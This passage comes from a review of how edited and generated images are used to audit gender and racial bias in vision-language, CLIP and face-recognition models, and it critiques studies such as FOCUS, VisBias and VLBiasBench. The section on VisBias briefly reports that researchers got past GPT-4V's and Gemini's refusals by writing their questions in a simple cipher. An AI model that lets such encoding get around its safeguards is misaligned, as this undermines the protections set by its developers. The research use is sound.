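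### Editing the person in a real scene

Generated scenes may differ from photographs in ways that affect the model, so Smith and colleagues kept the COCO scenes and edited the people. They chose photographs that each showed one person and cut out the rectangle around that person. They used InstructPix2Pix, as Jung and colleagues also did, to make masculine and feminine versions of the cutout, then pasted each version back into the scene.

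Many edits failed, so the team used CLIP to compare each edited person with real and edited people from the collection. They kept an edit if enough of the most similar pictures were real and enough showed the intended gender. Of 11,541 photographs, 3,973 had an acceptable version for each gender, and the resulting 7,946 images form the GENSYNTH dataset.

The team tested CLIP and four variants, all from 2021 or 2022. CLIP's MaxSkew for the top 25 was 0.27 on the unedited photographs of the 3,973 scenes and 0.23 on GENSYNTH. The models' scores also varied less on GENSYNTH, ranging from 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 on the unedited photographs. DebiasCLIP, which its makers had trained to be less biased on cropped faces, had the highest score on the unedited photographs.

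Smith and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that measured gender bias comes largely from associations with the scene rather than from gender itself. Every scene in GENSYNTH appears once with a man and once with a woman, so the background can't favour either. A model that ignored the person would rank the two versions side by side and score about 0.04. CLIP scored 0.23, which is far higher, and also well above the score of a random ranking. Most of the original score therefore remained after the background was ruled out as an explanation. The remaining score must come from the edited person, which could mean apparent gender or something the editor added, such as the pink clothes that the researchers worry about.

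Even the fall from 0.27 to 0.23 could be a result of the editing, because flaws that affect all the edited images could hide differences between models that have nothing to do with scenes. But a version of CLIP without the features that correlate most with gender in COCO barely changed its score, from 0.23 to 0.22. Flaws from the editor should have affected that model too, so this result favours the researchers' explanation.

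An auditor could check this more directly, without new images, by scoring only the edited version of each person that keeps the original gender. These images would have both the editor's flaws and COCO's link between scene and gender. If CLIP scored 0.27 on them, the drop would be due to the backgrounds, and if it scored 0.23, the drop would be due to the editing.

### Editing only the face

An image editor that redraws the whole person can change clothes and posture along with gender. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted the edits to the face. They chose 48 real photographs, eight each of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. Google's Nano Banana Pro then made ten versions of each photograph, one man and one woman for each of five apparent racial or ethnic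 groups: white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern. The 480 images form a dataset called FOCUS.

The edits were mostly confined to the face, where the average change was about six times as large as in the rest of the image. GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample. But about 12% of the images had a different facial expression from the other versions of the same photograph. Some also combined a woman's face with a man's body and clothes, or the reverse.

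The REFLECT tests consist of three tasks, run on five models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus from 2025, and DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 Vision from 2024. All five are well behind the models in use at the end of 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed.

In the first task, four of the models saw two versions of one photograph and had to choose one. The questions were who seemed likely to have the higher income, who seemed more educated, and whom the model would feel more comfortable asking for directions in the street, which the team calls perceived safety. The ten versions of a photograph form 45 pairs of groups. For each pair, the team calculated how often one group won. These are the average shares of comparisons won by the stronger group, which follow from the team's figures:

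| Model | Income | Education | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

Random choices would give about 56%, so all these preferences exceed chance, and those for income are extreme. For income, the models favoured men over women. They often chose White men, and they preferred almost every other group to Black women. For perceived safety, the models favoured women. The same faces can therefore appear advantaged or disadvantaged depending on the question, and an audit that used only one question would miss this difference.

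The second task showed one image at a time and asked for a salary bracket or a level of education. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly the same answer to everything. The other four models placed men in higher salary brackets on average, and mostly placed white people above others. GPT-5 and Llama gave women higher levels of education than men, while Qwen did the opposite.

In the third task, GPT-5, Gemini and Llama acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary from a portrait and a short biography. Every portrait in an occupation appeared with the same 50 biographies, which made 24,000 cases. Across all occupations, Llama's recommendations differed by race (p < 0.001), but GPT-5 and Gemini showed no significant effect of race or gender. Gemini had significant effects in particular occupations, such as race for cooks and gender for lawyers. GPT-5 had one such result in 12 tests, about what chance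 would produce. Chen and colleagues emphasise a more striking result, that changing only the face could change the salary, most of all for chief executives.

### Discarded answers and other editors

The team asked every forced-choice question twice, reversing the order of the pictures, so that a model's preference for the first picture would not affect the results. It discarded a comparison if the model refused to answer or chose a different picture the second time. This removed 19.2% of 6,480 comparisons, and refusals accounted for 87% of those removed. The total of 6,480 matches what a single model would face, but the team does not say which model it was.

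The team discarded 9% of the education comparisons, 13% of the income comparisons and 35% of those on perceived safety. Men and women were equally likely to remain, but the share that remained differed between races by about 4 percentage points overall and about 11 on perceived safety. The finding that models favour women on perceived safety therefore rests on two-thirds of the comparisons, and any ranking of races on that question is even less certain.

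Other checks support the main results. After the team removed images with a changed expression, the pattern for perceived safety stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.94). In a check on the salary brackets, men's average was 12.9% higher than women's across all images and 11.2% higher where face and body matched, so the mismatch explains little of the gap.

The check with a second editor is less reassuring. The team had OpenAI's GPT-5 Image edit 12 of the photographs and repeated only the second task, with three models. Chen and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively consistent. But they also report that for three of the six combinations of model and question, the two editors gave a gender gap in the same direction for only half the occupations, the rate expected by chance. With two photographs per occupation, the gaps are too imprecise to show whether the editor or chance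 caused the disagreement. The forced choices, which produced the largest effects, have not been checked with a second editor.

Individual answers were also unstable. Reversing an image left to right changed the salary bracket for 18% of images and the education level for 9%. Reversal does not change the person's race or gender, so an auditor who counted every changed answer between a counterfactual pair as bias would include many changes not caused by race or gender.

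### What the form of the question does

A forced choice exaggerates small preferences. The models could not answer that two faces looked equally likely to earn well. The team also set them to always give their most likely answer, so a model that leaned 51% to 49% towards one face would choose it every time and appear completely biased. The preference on income seems to be stronger than 51% to 49%, because the results barely changed when the team let the answers vary at random.

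The prompt's wording also matters because it instructed the model to estimate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if the judgments reflected stereotypes. A model that has learned a stereotype will reproduce it if it follows this instruction. Its answer is good evidence of what it has learned about people's prejudices, but much weaker evidence that it would apply them to a job applicant.

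The effects were far less certain when the models judged one face at a time. When the team allowed for the small number of photographs, the gender effect in the forced choices was distinguishable from zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, but the average gender gap in the single-image task was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight. On education, GPT-5 favoured men in the forced choice and women in the single-image task. The two tasks also used different wording, so the number of faces may not be the only reason the results differed.

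The forced choice does not seem to resemble any real use. An employer doesn't have two portraits of the same person with different faces, and an applicant normally comes with a work history. The salary task is closer to practice because it includes a biography, and in that task the newer models' overall effects were too small or inconsistent to detect. That is only one comparison, though, and PAIRS suggests that realistic tasks don't always reveal less bias. In the ten crime-related PAIRS scenes, racial bias appeared in the stories and descriptions but not in the answers to the either-or questions.

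### The same questions on unedited photographs

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions about 700 unedited photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of seven occupations, five racial groups and two genders. They tested GPT-4V (2023) and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When asked for a person's salary, education, politics or religion, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini refused at least 98.8% of the time. The team got answers from GPT-4V and Gemini, but not from GPT-4o, by writing the questions in a simple cipher. In REFLECT, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered such questions about salary and education without a cipher, so results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

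The team also compared two people in the same occupation, asking in separate queries whether the first earned more than the second and whether the first earned less. The model could avoid ranking them by answering "no" to both. GPT-4o gave different answers to the two questions for none of the 70 pairs, GPT-4V for 2.9%, Gemini for 7.1% and Llama 3.2 Vision for 11.4%. These models are older than those in REFLECT and the photographs are different, but the contrast with REFLECT's near-certain income choices suggests that the results depend heavily on whether a model has to pick someone.

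Huang and colleagues found clearer differences in free descriptions. The models used "doctor" more for men and "nurse" more for women, although the collection contains equal numbers of each. Other differences came from what happened to be in the pictures. Several models used "desk", "laptop" and "statue" more often for Asian people, and "pasta" for white people, presumably because those things were there. Ten photographs for each combination are too few to even out such accidents. (The team reports the strongest bias in a task in which the models completed personal forms. Those forms contained no photographs of people, so the result says little about how the models respond to faces.)

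Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on both collections to measure the effect of context. They compared how much the answers for each group differed from the overall distribution, on a scale where 0 means no difference. For salary, the difference was larger on the VisBias photographs for every group. It was 0.026 on VisBias and 0.002 on FOCUS for Middle Eastern people, and 0.019 and 0.004 for Black people. For education, the differences by gender were also larger on VisBias, but those for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people were larger on FOCUS.

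The team attributes the differences to confounders in real photographs. Confounders probably explain part of the differences, but the collections also cover different occupations. For example, VisBias includes basketball players and firefighters, and FOCUS includes teachers. FOCUS also shows every group in the same 48 scenes, which removes chance differences between photographs as well as systematic ones. To isolate the effect of context, an auditor would have to compare edited and unedited images from the same collection, as Smith and colleagues did with COCO.

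## Unintended changes that image generators introduce

If an image generator changes a man into a woman and also adds a smile, a hiring tool that gives smiling applicants higher scores will appear biased toward women. Such unintended changes happen because generators learn which features occur together in their training images, so changing one feature tends to change the others.

### Correlated attributes

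A generator learns to produce pictures like those in its training collection. If most of the older men in the collection have beards, the generator will associate age with beards, and it may apply that association to women too. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), an existing editing method put dark patches on some women's chins when it made their faces older, which the paper attributes to the link between age and beards among men. Shukla found that requests to alter a smile, eye colour or hair often changed the clothing, background or lighting too.

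Medical scans allow clearer measurements, because software can estimate a patient's age, sex or disease from a scan before and after an edit. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) edited chest X-rays to add or remove pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Patients with effusion in their data were about four years older on average than those without it. One version of their editor kept the patient's age fixed, and another picked a new age to match the learned association between age and effusion. A separate age predictor showed that the first version shifted apparent age by 3.5 years on average and the second by 9.7. The predictor was off by about 3 years even when the researchers had asked for a specific age, so most of the 3.5 is probably measurement error.

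Keeping the other attributes fixed did not always work. When the researchers changed only the size of the lungs, a disease predictor changed its answer about 32% of the time, although they had told the editor to leave the disease alone. (Some of these changes may be the predictor's fault, since effusion compresses the lungs and the predictor may have learned to treat small lungs as a sign of it.)

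A learned association can also block an edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attempt to add beards to women's faces, a very rare combination in the CelebA training photographs. A method that follows the learned combinations barely changed the pictures and changed a classifier's prediction on only 1.3% of the faces. An older method that forces the change did so on 75%, but the beards looked pasted on. An auditor who needs a rare combination may therefore have to choose between an unrealistic edit and almost no edit.

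### Exaggerated attributes

Some edits make an attribute more obvious than it is in real images. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, measured this on a large collection of chest X-rays. They trained software to predict race, sex and pleural effusion from real scans, then ran it on edited ones. They scored the predictions by AUC, roughly the chance that the software ranks a random scan with the attribute above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 50%. If an edit changes only the intended attribute, the scores should match those on real scans.

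| Scans | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.8% | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Race edited, standard training | 99.0% | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| Race edited, revised training | 98.7% | 99.5% | 94.3% |
| Sex edited, standard training | 97.1% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Sex edited, revised training | 93.3% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| Disease edited, standard training | 97.3% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Disease edited, revised training | 93.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% |

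With standard training, changing a patient's sex made the disease easier to recognise, and changing the disease made race easier to recognise. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. It comes from a training step that rewards the generator when a predictor recognises every attribute on the patient's record. Suppose the predictor gives a patient's mild effusion a probability of 65%. If the researchers change only the patient's race, the record still lists an effusion, so training pushes the probability towards 100% and the disease looks more severe.

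Their revised training keeps the target for the disease at 65%. This nearly eliminated the changes to other attributes, but the edited attribute remained exaggerated. Race also appears differently in edited scans than in real ones. A race predictor trained only on the race-edited scans scored about 81% on real scans, so it evidently learned some cues that are weaker or absent in real patients.

Amplification can make an audit overstate or understate a tool's bias. If race is more visible in the edited scans than in real ones, it may affect a diagnostic tool's output more than it would in a hospital. But if the edits also make the disease clearer, they can hide a bias that affects only borderline cases.

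The usual way to strengthen an edit in a diffusion model causes the same problem, as Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain. The editor works from a description of the wanted image, such as "woman, young, smiling", and favours images in proportion to

p(image) × p(description | image)^ω

where ω is the strength of the guidance. Raising ω strengthens everything in the description, including the parts that were already true of the original. In one of their examples, a strongly guided smile edit made the person look older and added glasses. The paper's remedy is to use separate strengths for the attributes that should change and the attributes that should not:

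p(image) × p(changed attributes | image)^ω₁ × p(other attributes | image)^ω₂

Editing sex in chest X-rays raised AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and by 0.6 points with separate guidance strengths. Using separate strengths requires a generator that takes each attribute as a separate input, so an auditor can't apply this method to a commercial editor that accepts only written instructions.

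### Loss of identity

A counterfactual pair should show the same person twice. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) tested whether three editing methods meet this condition on retinal scans. The edits were meant to change the signs of macular degeneration, an eye disease, while still showing the same eye. One of the methods, SDEdit, adds random noise to the original scan and then removes it while following a new description. More noise allows a bigger edit but erases more of the original.

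Four clinically trained readers each judged 240 pairs of scans without knowing which method had made them. When the team had chosen SDEdit's settings for realism and successful editing, readers judged more of its pairs to show different eyes than the same eye. With the other two methods, they recognised the same eye about as well as they did in pairs of real scans. All three methods produced realistic images and were about equally good at editing the disease, so the usual quality scores did not reveal this problem. Software trained to recognise individual eyes did detect the change in the eye's identity, and gentler settings reduced it with little loss of realism.

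Unintended changes are hard to notice in retinal images because the differences between one eye and another are subtle. People notice changes in a face more easily, but even a few failed edits matter in a test of face verification. If an edit makes the person look like somebody else, the system is right to reject the pair, but the auditor will count the rejection as a false non-match.

### Uneven quality between groups

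Generators may also work better for some groups than for others. Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, generated faces of women and men from four ethnic groups with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a modified version called Realistic Vision. They used names to specify the people, some of them celebrities and some not. They then edited each face to look younger or older, to smile, or to have sunglasses or facial hair. In three surveys of 85 people each, participants rated how well the edits matched the instructions. These are the shares of edits rated at least 3 out of 5:

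| Faces | East Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision, not celebrities | 87.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% | 83.8% |
| Realistic Vision, celebrities | 78.4% | 69.5% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, celebrities | 79.9% | 65.2% | 72.3% | 69.9% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that people rated images of majority groups as higher in quality. Their figures for the unedited faces support this only in the first set, where white faces scored highest. In the third set white faces scored lowest, though the differences were not statistically significant. An auditor therefore has to measure which group's images are worst for the generator and edits she plans to use, because she can't infer it from how common each group is online.

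Failed edits can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests face verification by adding sunglasses to faces, but the sunglasses appear on 80% of the East Asian faces and only 65% of the Black ones. A larger share of the Black faces will be easy to match because nothing covers the eyes, so the measured error rate for Black people will be too low.

### Traces of the editing process

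An editor often redraws the whole picture, including the parts that are meant to stay the same. Small differences in sharpness or colour may be invisible to people but still affect a model's answer. One way to measure this is to tell the editor to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports such a control on 500 photographs. The researchers asked a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, whether a statement about each picture was true, false or undecided. They compared its answers on the original, on an "unchanged" copy from the editor and on a copy from which the editor had removed an object. These are the flip rates:

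| How the model answered | "Unchanged" copy | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | 8.0% | 13.8% |

The researchers correctly conclude that traces of editing alone do not explain the effect of removing objects, but the traces are not negligible. The flip rate for "unchanged" copies was more than a third of the rate for real edits when the model answered first, and more than half when it reasoned first. Simply subtracting the rate for copies from the rate for real edits leaves an effect of 5.8 percentage points in both cases. Without this control, an auditor would have reported 9.4% when the model answered first and 13.8% when it reasoned first.

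This experiment tested the removal of objects, such as a backpack, not changes to people's race or gender. It also used only one model, so its figures can't be used to correct audits of faces. Some of the 8.0% may have nothing to do with the editor, because a model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time. Running the model twice on the original photograph would measure this variation.

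The control also misses any change that comes with a particular request. For example, telling an image editor to change nothing will not reproduce the earrings that Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed when their generator turned dark-skinned men into women. A stricter control for a gender audit would replace a woman's face with that of another woman of the same apparent age and race, so that gender could not explain any resulting flips.

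A related safeguard is to pass both images in a pair through the generator. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* compares each edited image with a reconstruction of the original, as Thong and colleagues did for skin tone. This cancels traces that the generator leaves in both images, but not those that only the edit leaves.

### A test that flags fair models

Errors in edited images become more serious when an auditor uses those images to declare a model biased. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, built a test that uses edited images to check for bias in software that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays. A generator makes an Asian, a Black and a White version of each scan, and the software diagnoses all three. A statistical test then flags the software as biased if its diagnoses depend on race more than chance would explain.

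The team first tried the method on 1,000 simple classifiers. The data were artificial lists of numbers, not images, so the team knew the true influence of the protected attribute. The test flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers, but also 22.0% of the fair ones.

Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 diagnostic models, of which 100 are biased. At these rates she flags 96 of the biased models and 198 of the 900 fair ones. Only about a third of the flagged models are biased. In general,

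share of flagged models that are biased = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of all models that are biased, s is the share of biased models that the test catches, and f is the false alarm rate. If half of the models were biased, 81% of the flags would be correct. With one biased model in ten, a false alarm rate of 5% would raise the share of correct flags from 33% to 68%.

A pass is much more informative than a flag. In the first example, 706 models pass, and only about 4 of them are biased. The auditor could reasonably use the test to decide which models to investigate further, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to reject a product.

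The 22.0% partly reflects a loose definition of "fair". Ma and colleagues counted a classifier as fair if the attribute left its expected prediction unchanged in more than about 80% of cases, so some of the false alarms were small but real effects. Others probably came from the generator. The team set the test to flag 5% of perfectly fair models by chance, but it flagged at least 25% of the fair classifiers on some tasks when they removed the step that separates the protected attribute from the rest of the data. Adding more scans would not fix this kind of error, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to any consistent difference, including one the generator introduced.

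On two collections of real X-rays, the test caught about 96% of the biased models, with false alarm rates of 15.3% and 14.7%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because nobody knows how much race truly affects these models. The team used the same generator to help decide which models were fair, so an error in the generator could distort both the test results and the standard for judging them. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. An auditor who checks a fair model on five diseases, with a 15% risk each time, would get at least one false alarm 56% of the time if the results were independent.

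### What other checks can rule out

People who look at every image can catch failed edits, visible extras and obvious changes of identity. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) reviewed all their generated images by hand, including pictures of animals with an extra leg, and kept 91 of 100 animals. It is harder to judge whether a face still looks the same age after a change of gender. Reviewers disagree even about edits to objects. In *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 128 edits to everyday and driving scenes and agreed on whether the edit was valid in 87% of cases. Human review also can't rule out differences that people don't see. For example, software can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, a task that Ma and colleagues describe as beyond human ability.

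If people rate the faces for particular features, the auditor can adjust for those features statistically, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did for the beards that their generator added. This adjustment can rule out a rated feature as the explanation only if some of the edited faces lack it. If an editor adds glasses to every face it makes older, no regression can separate the effect of age from the effect of glasses.

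Automatic detectors are cheaper than human raters and can detect changes that people miss, but some are poor substitutes for human judgment. Rosenberg and colleagues compared standard similarity scores with people's opinions on whether an edit had worked and whether the image still showed the same person. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Ding and colleagues' detector did better, again on objects, not people. It outlines the object that should change, then accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and less than 30% of those outside it have. Its decisions matched the two reviewers' in 90% and 95% of cases. A detector like this can rule out large changes outside the outline, but not unwanted changes inside it. If an editor altered a man's age along with his race, for example, both changes would be inside the face.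 The same limit applies to Chen and colleagues' check that their edits stayed mostly within the face.

An edit can also exaggerate signs of disease, which raises a detector's score. In the X-rays of Xia and colleagues, the disease was easier to recognise after the sex edit. An auditor who checked only that the disease was still recognisable would have missed this change. She has to compare the detector's scores for edited and real scans, and treat an increase as a warning as well as a decrease.

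Repeating an audit with a second editor can show whether a result depends on the quirks of the first. Ding and colleagues scored how consistent a model's answers and explanations were with the edited pictures. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.60 when they switched editors, and from 0.61 to 0.53 when they switched the language model that did the scoring. This suggests that the choice of editor matters little for edits to objects, but the second editor that Chen and colleagues tried on faces gave less consistent results. Two editors can also make the same mistake, since they may have learned the same associations from similar photographs.

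### What filtering leaves out

Most teams discard the edits that fail these checks. The researchers who ran the "unchanged" control kept only 35.5% of the candidates from one collection and 41.1% from another. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded all of Stable Diffusion's pictures of non-celebrities because the quality was too poor, so their results cover only the sets that the generators handled reasonably well.

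Filtering can also change who is in the test. The annotators who checked edits for Jung and colleagues rejected more edits that started from images of men than from images of women. An auditor can restore equal numbers of women and men, but the men who remain may not be typical. Suppose half the men in a collection have beards, and a smile classifier makes errors on 10% of the bearded men and 2% of the others, or 6% overall. If an editor can turn 90% of the clean-shaven men into convincing women but only 30% of the bearded men, only a quarter of the men left after filtering will have beards. The same classifier's error rate on their original photographs will be 4%.

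The problem is worse when the model that filters the images is also the one being tested. SocialCounterfactuals and GENSYNTH both used CLIP to select images and then tested CLIP on them. Such a filter favours pictures in which CLIP easily recognises the person's gender, which could make CLIP seem more sensitive to gender than it is on ordinary photographs.

Leaving the bad edits in can greatly inflate an error rate, as the unfiltered CounterFace pairs suggest. With edited photographs, an auditor can measure what the filter does to the sample by running the system on all the original photographs and comparing the group gap with the gap on the originals whose edits passed the filter. If the two gaps differ, the remaining pairs do not represent the original collection. Fully generated faces have no originals, so for them she can only report how many images from each group she discarded and why.

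## Whether generated test sets reproduce results from real ones

An auditor who has filtered her generated images still doesn't know whether they would lead to the same conclusions as photographs. She can find out by running the same systems on both. Several teams have done this, but most compared the systems' overall performance, not how much worse they did on one group than on another.

### An early test with six systems

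Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, tried to imitate Multi-PIE, a collection of photographs in which lighting, expression and pose vary in a controlled way. They used StyleGAN2 to generate faces of 64 fictional people, made variations of each, and ran six face recognition systems on the real and generated faces. They set each threshold to accept 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people, then measured how often the systems failed to match two images of the same person. Of the 18 error rates on generated faces, 12 were within 5 percentage points of the corresponding rate on real faces.

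The team concluded that the generated faces often give error rates and rankings similar to those from real faces. That is fair for lighting and pose, but not for expression, where the system with the fewest errors on real faces (14%) had the most on generated ones (50%).

Colbois and colleagues suspect that their generated faces looked too much alike. Lookalikes force the match threshold up, which causes more false non-matches. In the worst false matches they show for one system, both faces always look feminine. The researchers doubt that the system was the cause, since a bias against women should have shown up on the real faces too. An auditor with only the generated faces could easily have blamed the system for a lack of variety among the generated women.

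### Twenty-four models on nineteen datasets

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*. They tested 24 face recognition models on 7 widely used collections of photographs and 12 generated datasets. They drew 3,000 pairs of images of the same person and 3,000 pairs of images of different people from each generated dataset.

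They mainly wanted to know whether a generated dataset puts the models in the same order as the real ones do. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. Rank the n models from best to worst on each of two datasets, and let d_i be the difference between model i's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d_i² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If the two orders are identical, every d_i is 0 and ρ is 1. An exactly reversed order gives −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. With four models, swapping the top two gives 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ 60, or 0.8.

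The table shows six of the generated datasets. The mean correlation covers four error measures and all seven real datasets. FID measures visual similarity to real photographs, and a lower FID means more similar.

| Dataset | Mean rank correlation | Correlation at zero false matches | FID, range over five real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 | 0.79 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 | 0.77 | 52–92 |
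| DCFace | 0.77 | 0.67 | 37–68 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 0.59 | 26–58 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 | 0.09 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 | −0.56 | 230–352 |

The other six scored between 0.40 and 0.73. With 24 models, a correlation of 0.87 means that a model's rank typically differs by three or four places. Real datasets don't agree perfectly with each other either, and the best two generated ones agreed with real data almost as closely.

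The two datasets built specifically for evaluation did worst. Colbois and colleagues made one of them, SynMulti-PIE, so their encouraging result with six systems did not carry over to 24. The invented people in the other, ControlFace10k, look too similar to one another. That similarity would explain a meaningless ranking, but not why better models tended to rank lower, which the paper does not explain.

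Seven of the 24 models were trained only on generated faces, two of them on faces from Vec2Face. This could give those two an advantage on the Vec2Face test, but that advantage would probably lower the test's agreement with real datasets, so it doesn't explain Vec2Face's high score. A bigger limitation is that the models range from weak to very strong, which makes them easier to rank. The ranking may still be off by three or four places, so a buyer can't rely on it to choose between two good products.

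### The strictest threshold

For nine of the 12 generated datasets, agreement was lowest when the team set the threshold so that no pair of different people passed. That threshold lies just above the score of the most similar pair, so a single odd pair out of 3,000 can determine the result. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the low agreement to generators that sometimes draw two supposedly different people almost identically. But real datasets are also unstable at this threshold. Their average correlations with one another ranged from 0.58 to 0.78, so MorphFace's 0.79 is no worse.

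The error rates matched less well than the rankings. On average, a model's accuracy on MorphFace or Vec2Face differed from its accuracy on real photographs by about 3 percentage points. At the zero-false-match threshold, its false non-match rate differed by 24 points.

A generated dataset with 3,000 comparisons is far too small to compare groups' false match rates at a strict threshold. At NIST's overall rate of 3 in 100,000, a model would make about 0.09 false matches on average in that many comparisons. This is a serious weakness for bias audits, because NIST finds the largest differences between groups in false matches at strict thresholds.

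### Why visual similarity did not identify the best datasets

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two collections as a whole. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and the distance is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ is the average of the features, Σ describes how they vary together, Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and r and g stand for real and generated. Datasets with a very high FID were consistently poor substitutes for photographs. But CemiFace was closer than MorphFace to all five real datasets and still ranked the models less reliably.

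FID doesn't measure whether pictures are matched to the right people. Shuffling all the names in a dataset would leave its FID unchanged but make the dataset useless for testing verification. The researchers think a good dataset needs varied pictures of each person and clear differences between people. FID also doesn't use group labels, so a dataset could score well overall even if nearly all its lookalikes were Black women.

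### Ranking models is not the same as reproducing a gap

The 2026 comparison did not break its results down by demographic group. Its findings therefore don't show whether MorphFace or Vec2Face would reveal the same biases as photographs. An invented example shows how far the two questions can come apart. Suppose an auditor tests three models on equal numbers of women and men and gets these error rates:

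| Model | Photographs, women | Photographs, men | Generated, women | Generated, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| B | 8% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| C | 12% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

The three models have overall error rates of 3%, 6% and 9% on both the photographs and the generated faces, so the rank correlation between the two datasets is 1. But every model makes twice as many errors on women as on men in the photographs, and none shows any gap on the generated faces.

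*Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) reports that models trained on generated faces had a wider spread of accuracy between racial groups than a model trained on real ones. Although this result concerns training data rather than test data, it suggests that generated faces can be less faithful for some groups than for others.

Rosenberg and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They measured one face recognition model's accuracy for eight groups on real photographs from LFW and on their three sets of diffusion-generated faces. They did this to evaluate the generated faces, not to audit the model. Because they tested only one model, we can't tell from their results whether a generated dataset would distinguish a system with a large accuracy gap between groups from one with a small gap.

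### Swapping photographs into VLBiasBench

Two benchmarks for vision-language models include checks that concern social bias. For *VLBiasBench*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) generated 46,848 images with Stable Diffusion XL and wrote questions about them. To check whether real images gave the same results, they kept the race and gender questions but replaced the generated images of people with FairFace photographs that had the same labels.

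On multiple-choice questions, accuracy changed by an average of 3.4 percentage points for race and 3.0 for gender across 15 models. It changed by no more than 3.5 points for twelve of the models, but by 7 to 15 points for the other three, which were from the MiniGPT family.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a high degree of consistency, but the test was easy to pass. They used only questions for which the evidence is in the text, not the picture, so a model that ignored the pictures would have shown no change. The figures are also averages over all groups, so they could hide a gap like the one in the invented example.

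The second check does compare gaps between groups. The team asked 17 models to write a story about the person in each picture, and software scored how positive each story was, from −1 to 1. A model's bias score was the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. The team ranked the models by this score, once using photographs and once using generated images, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.993 for race and 0.988 for gender.

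Results from the generated and real test sets agree very strongly on which models have large gaps, but not on how large the gaps are. On photographs, the gaps were on average 32% smaller for race and 24% smaller for gender. The team suggests this is because the FairFace photographs are simple portraits, which gave the models less to react to.

The score also doesn't show which group fared worst. A model could write its gloomiest stories about Asian people in one set of images and about Black people in the other, and still get the same score on both. The ranking may also partly reflect how the models write. One model that gave extremely brief answers had the smallest gap on both kinds of image, and would probably have a small gap on any images. The rankings were almost as stable when the team used images from two other generators, with correlations of 0.968 to 0.996.

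### Checking VIGNETTE against photographs

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed models pictures of two generated people side by side and asked them to choose one, for example to hire as a cook. It then repeated the test with photographs from the PATA collection. This check covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, two activities (cooking and programming) and ten groups (women and men from five racial groups).

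This comparison is closer to what an auditor needs, because it shows how often each model chose each group. Across the 100 rates, the average difference between photographs and generated images was 2.9 percentage points. Raj and colleagues say the two sets of results align closely for most groups, but they report no correlation or significance test.

The average hides some large errors. When LLaVA 1.6 chose a cook, it selected Black people 50% of the time in photographs and never in generated images. It selected white people 50% of the time in both. An auditor who used only the generated images would have reported a gap of 50 points that the photographs did not show. (GPT-5.2 also has a difference of 40 points for East Asian men in programming, but this looks like a misprint of 43.75% as 3.75%. All the model's other figures are multiples of 1/48, and 3.75% is not.)

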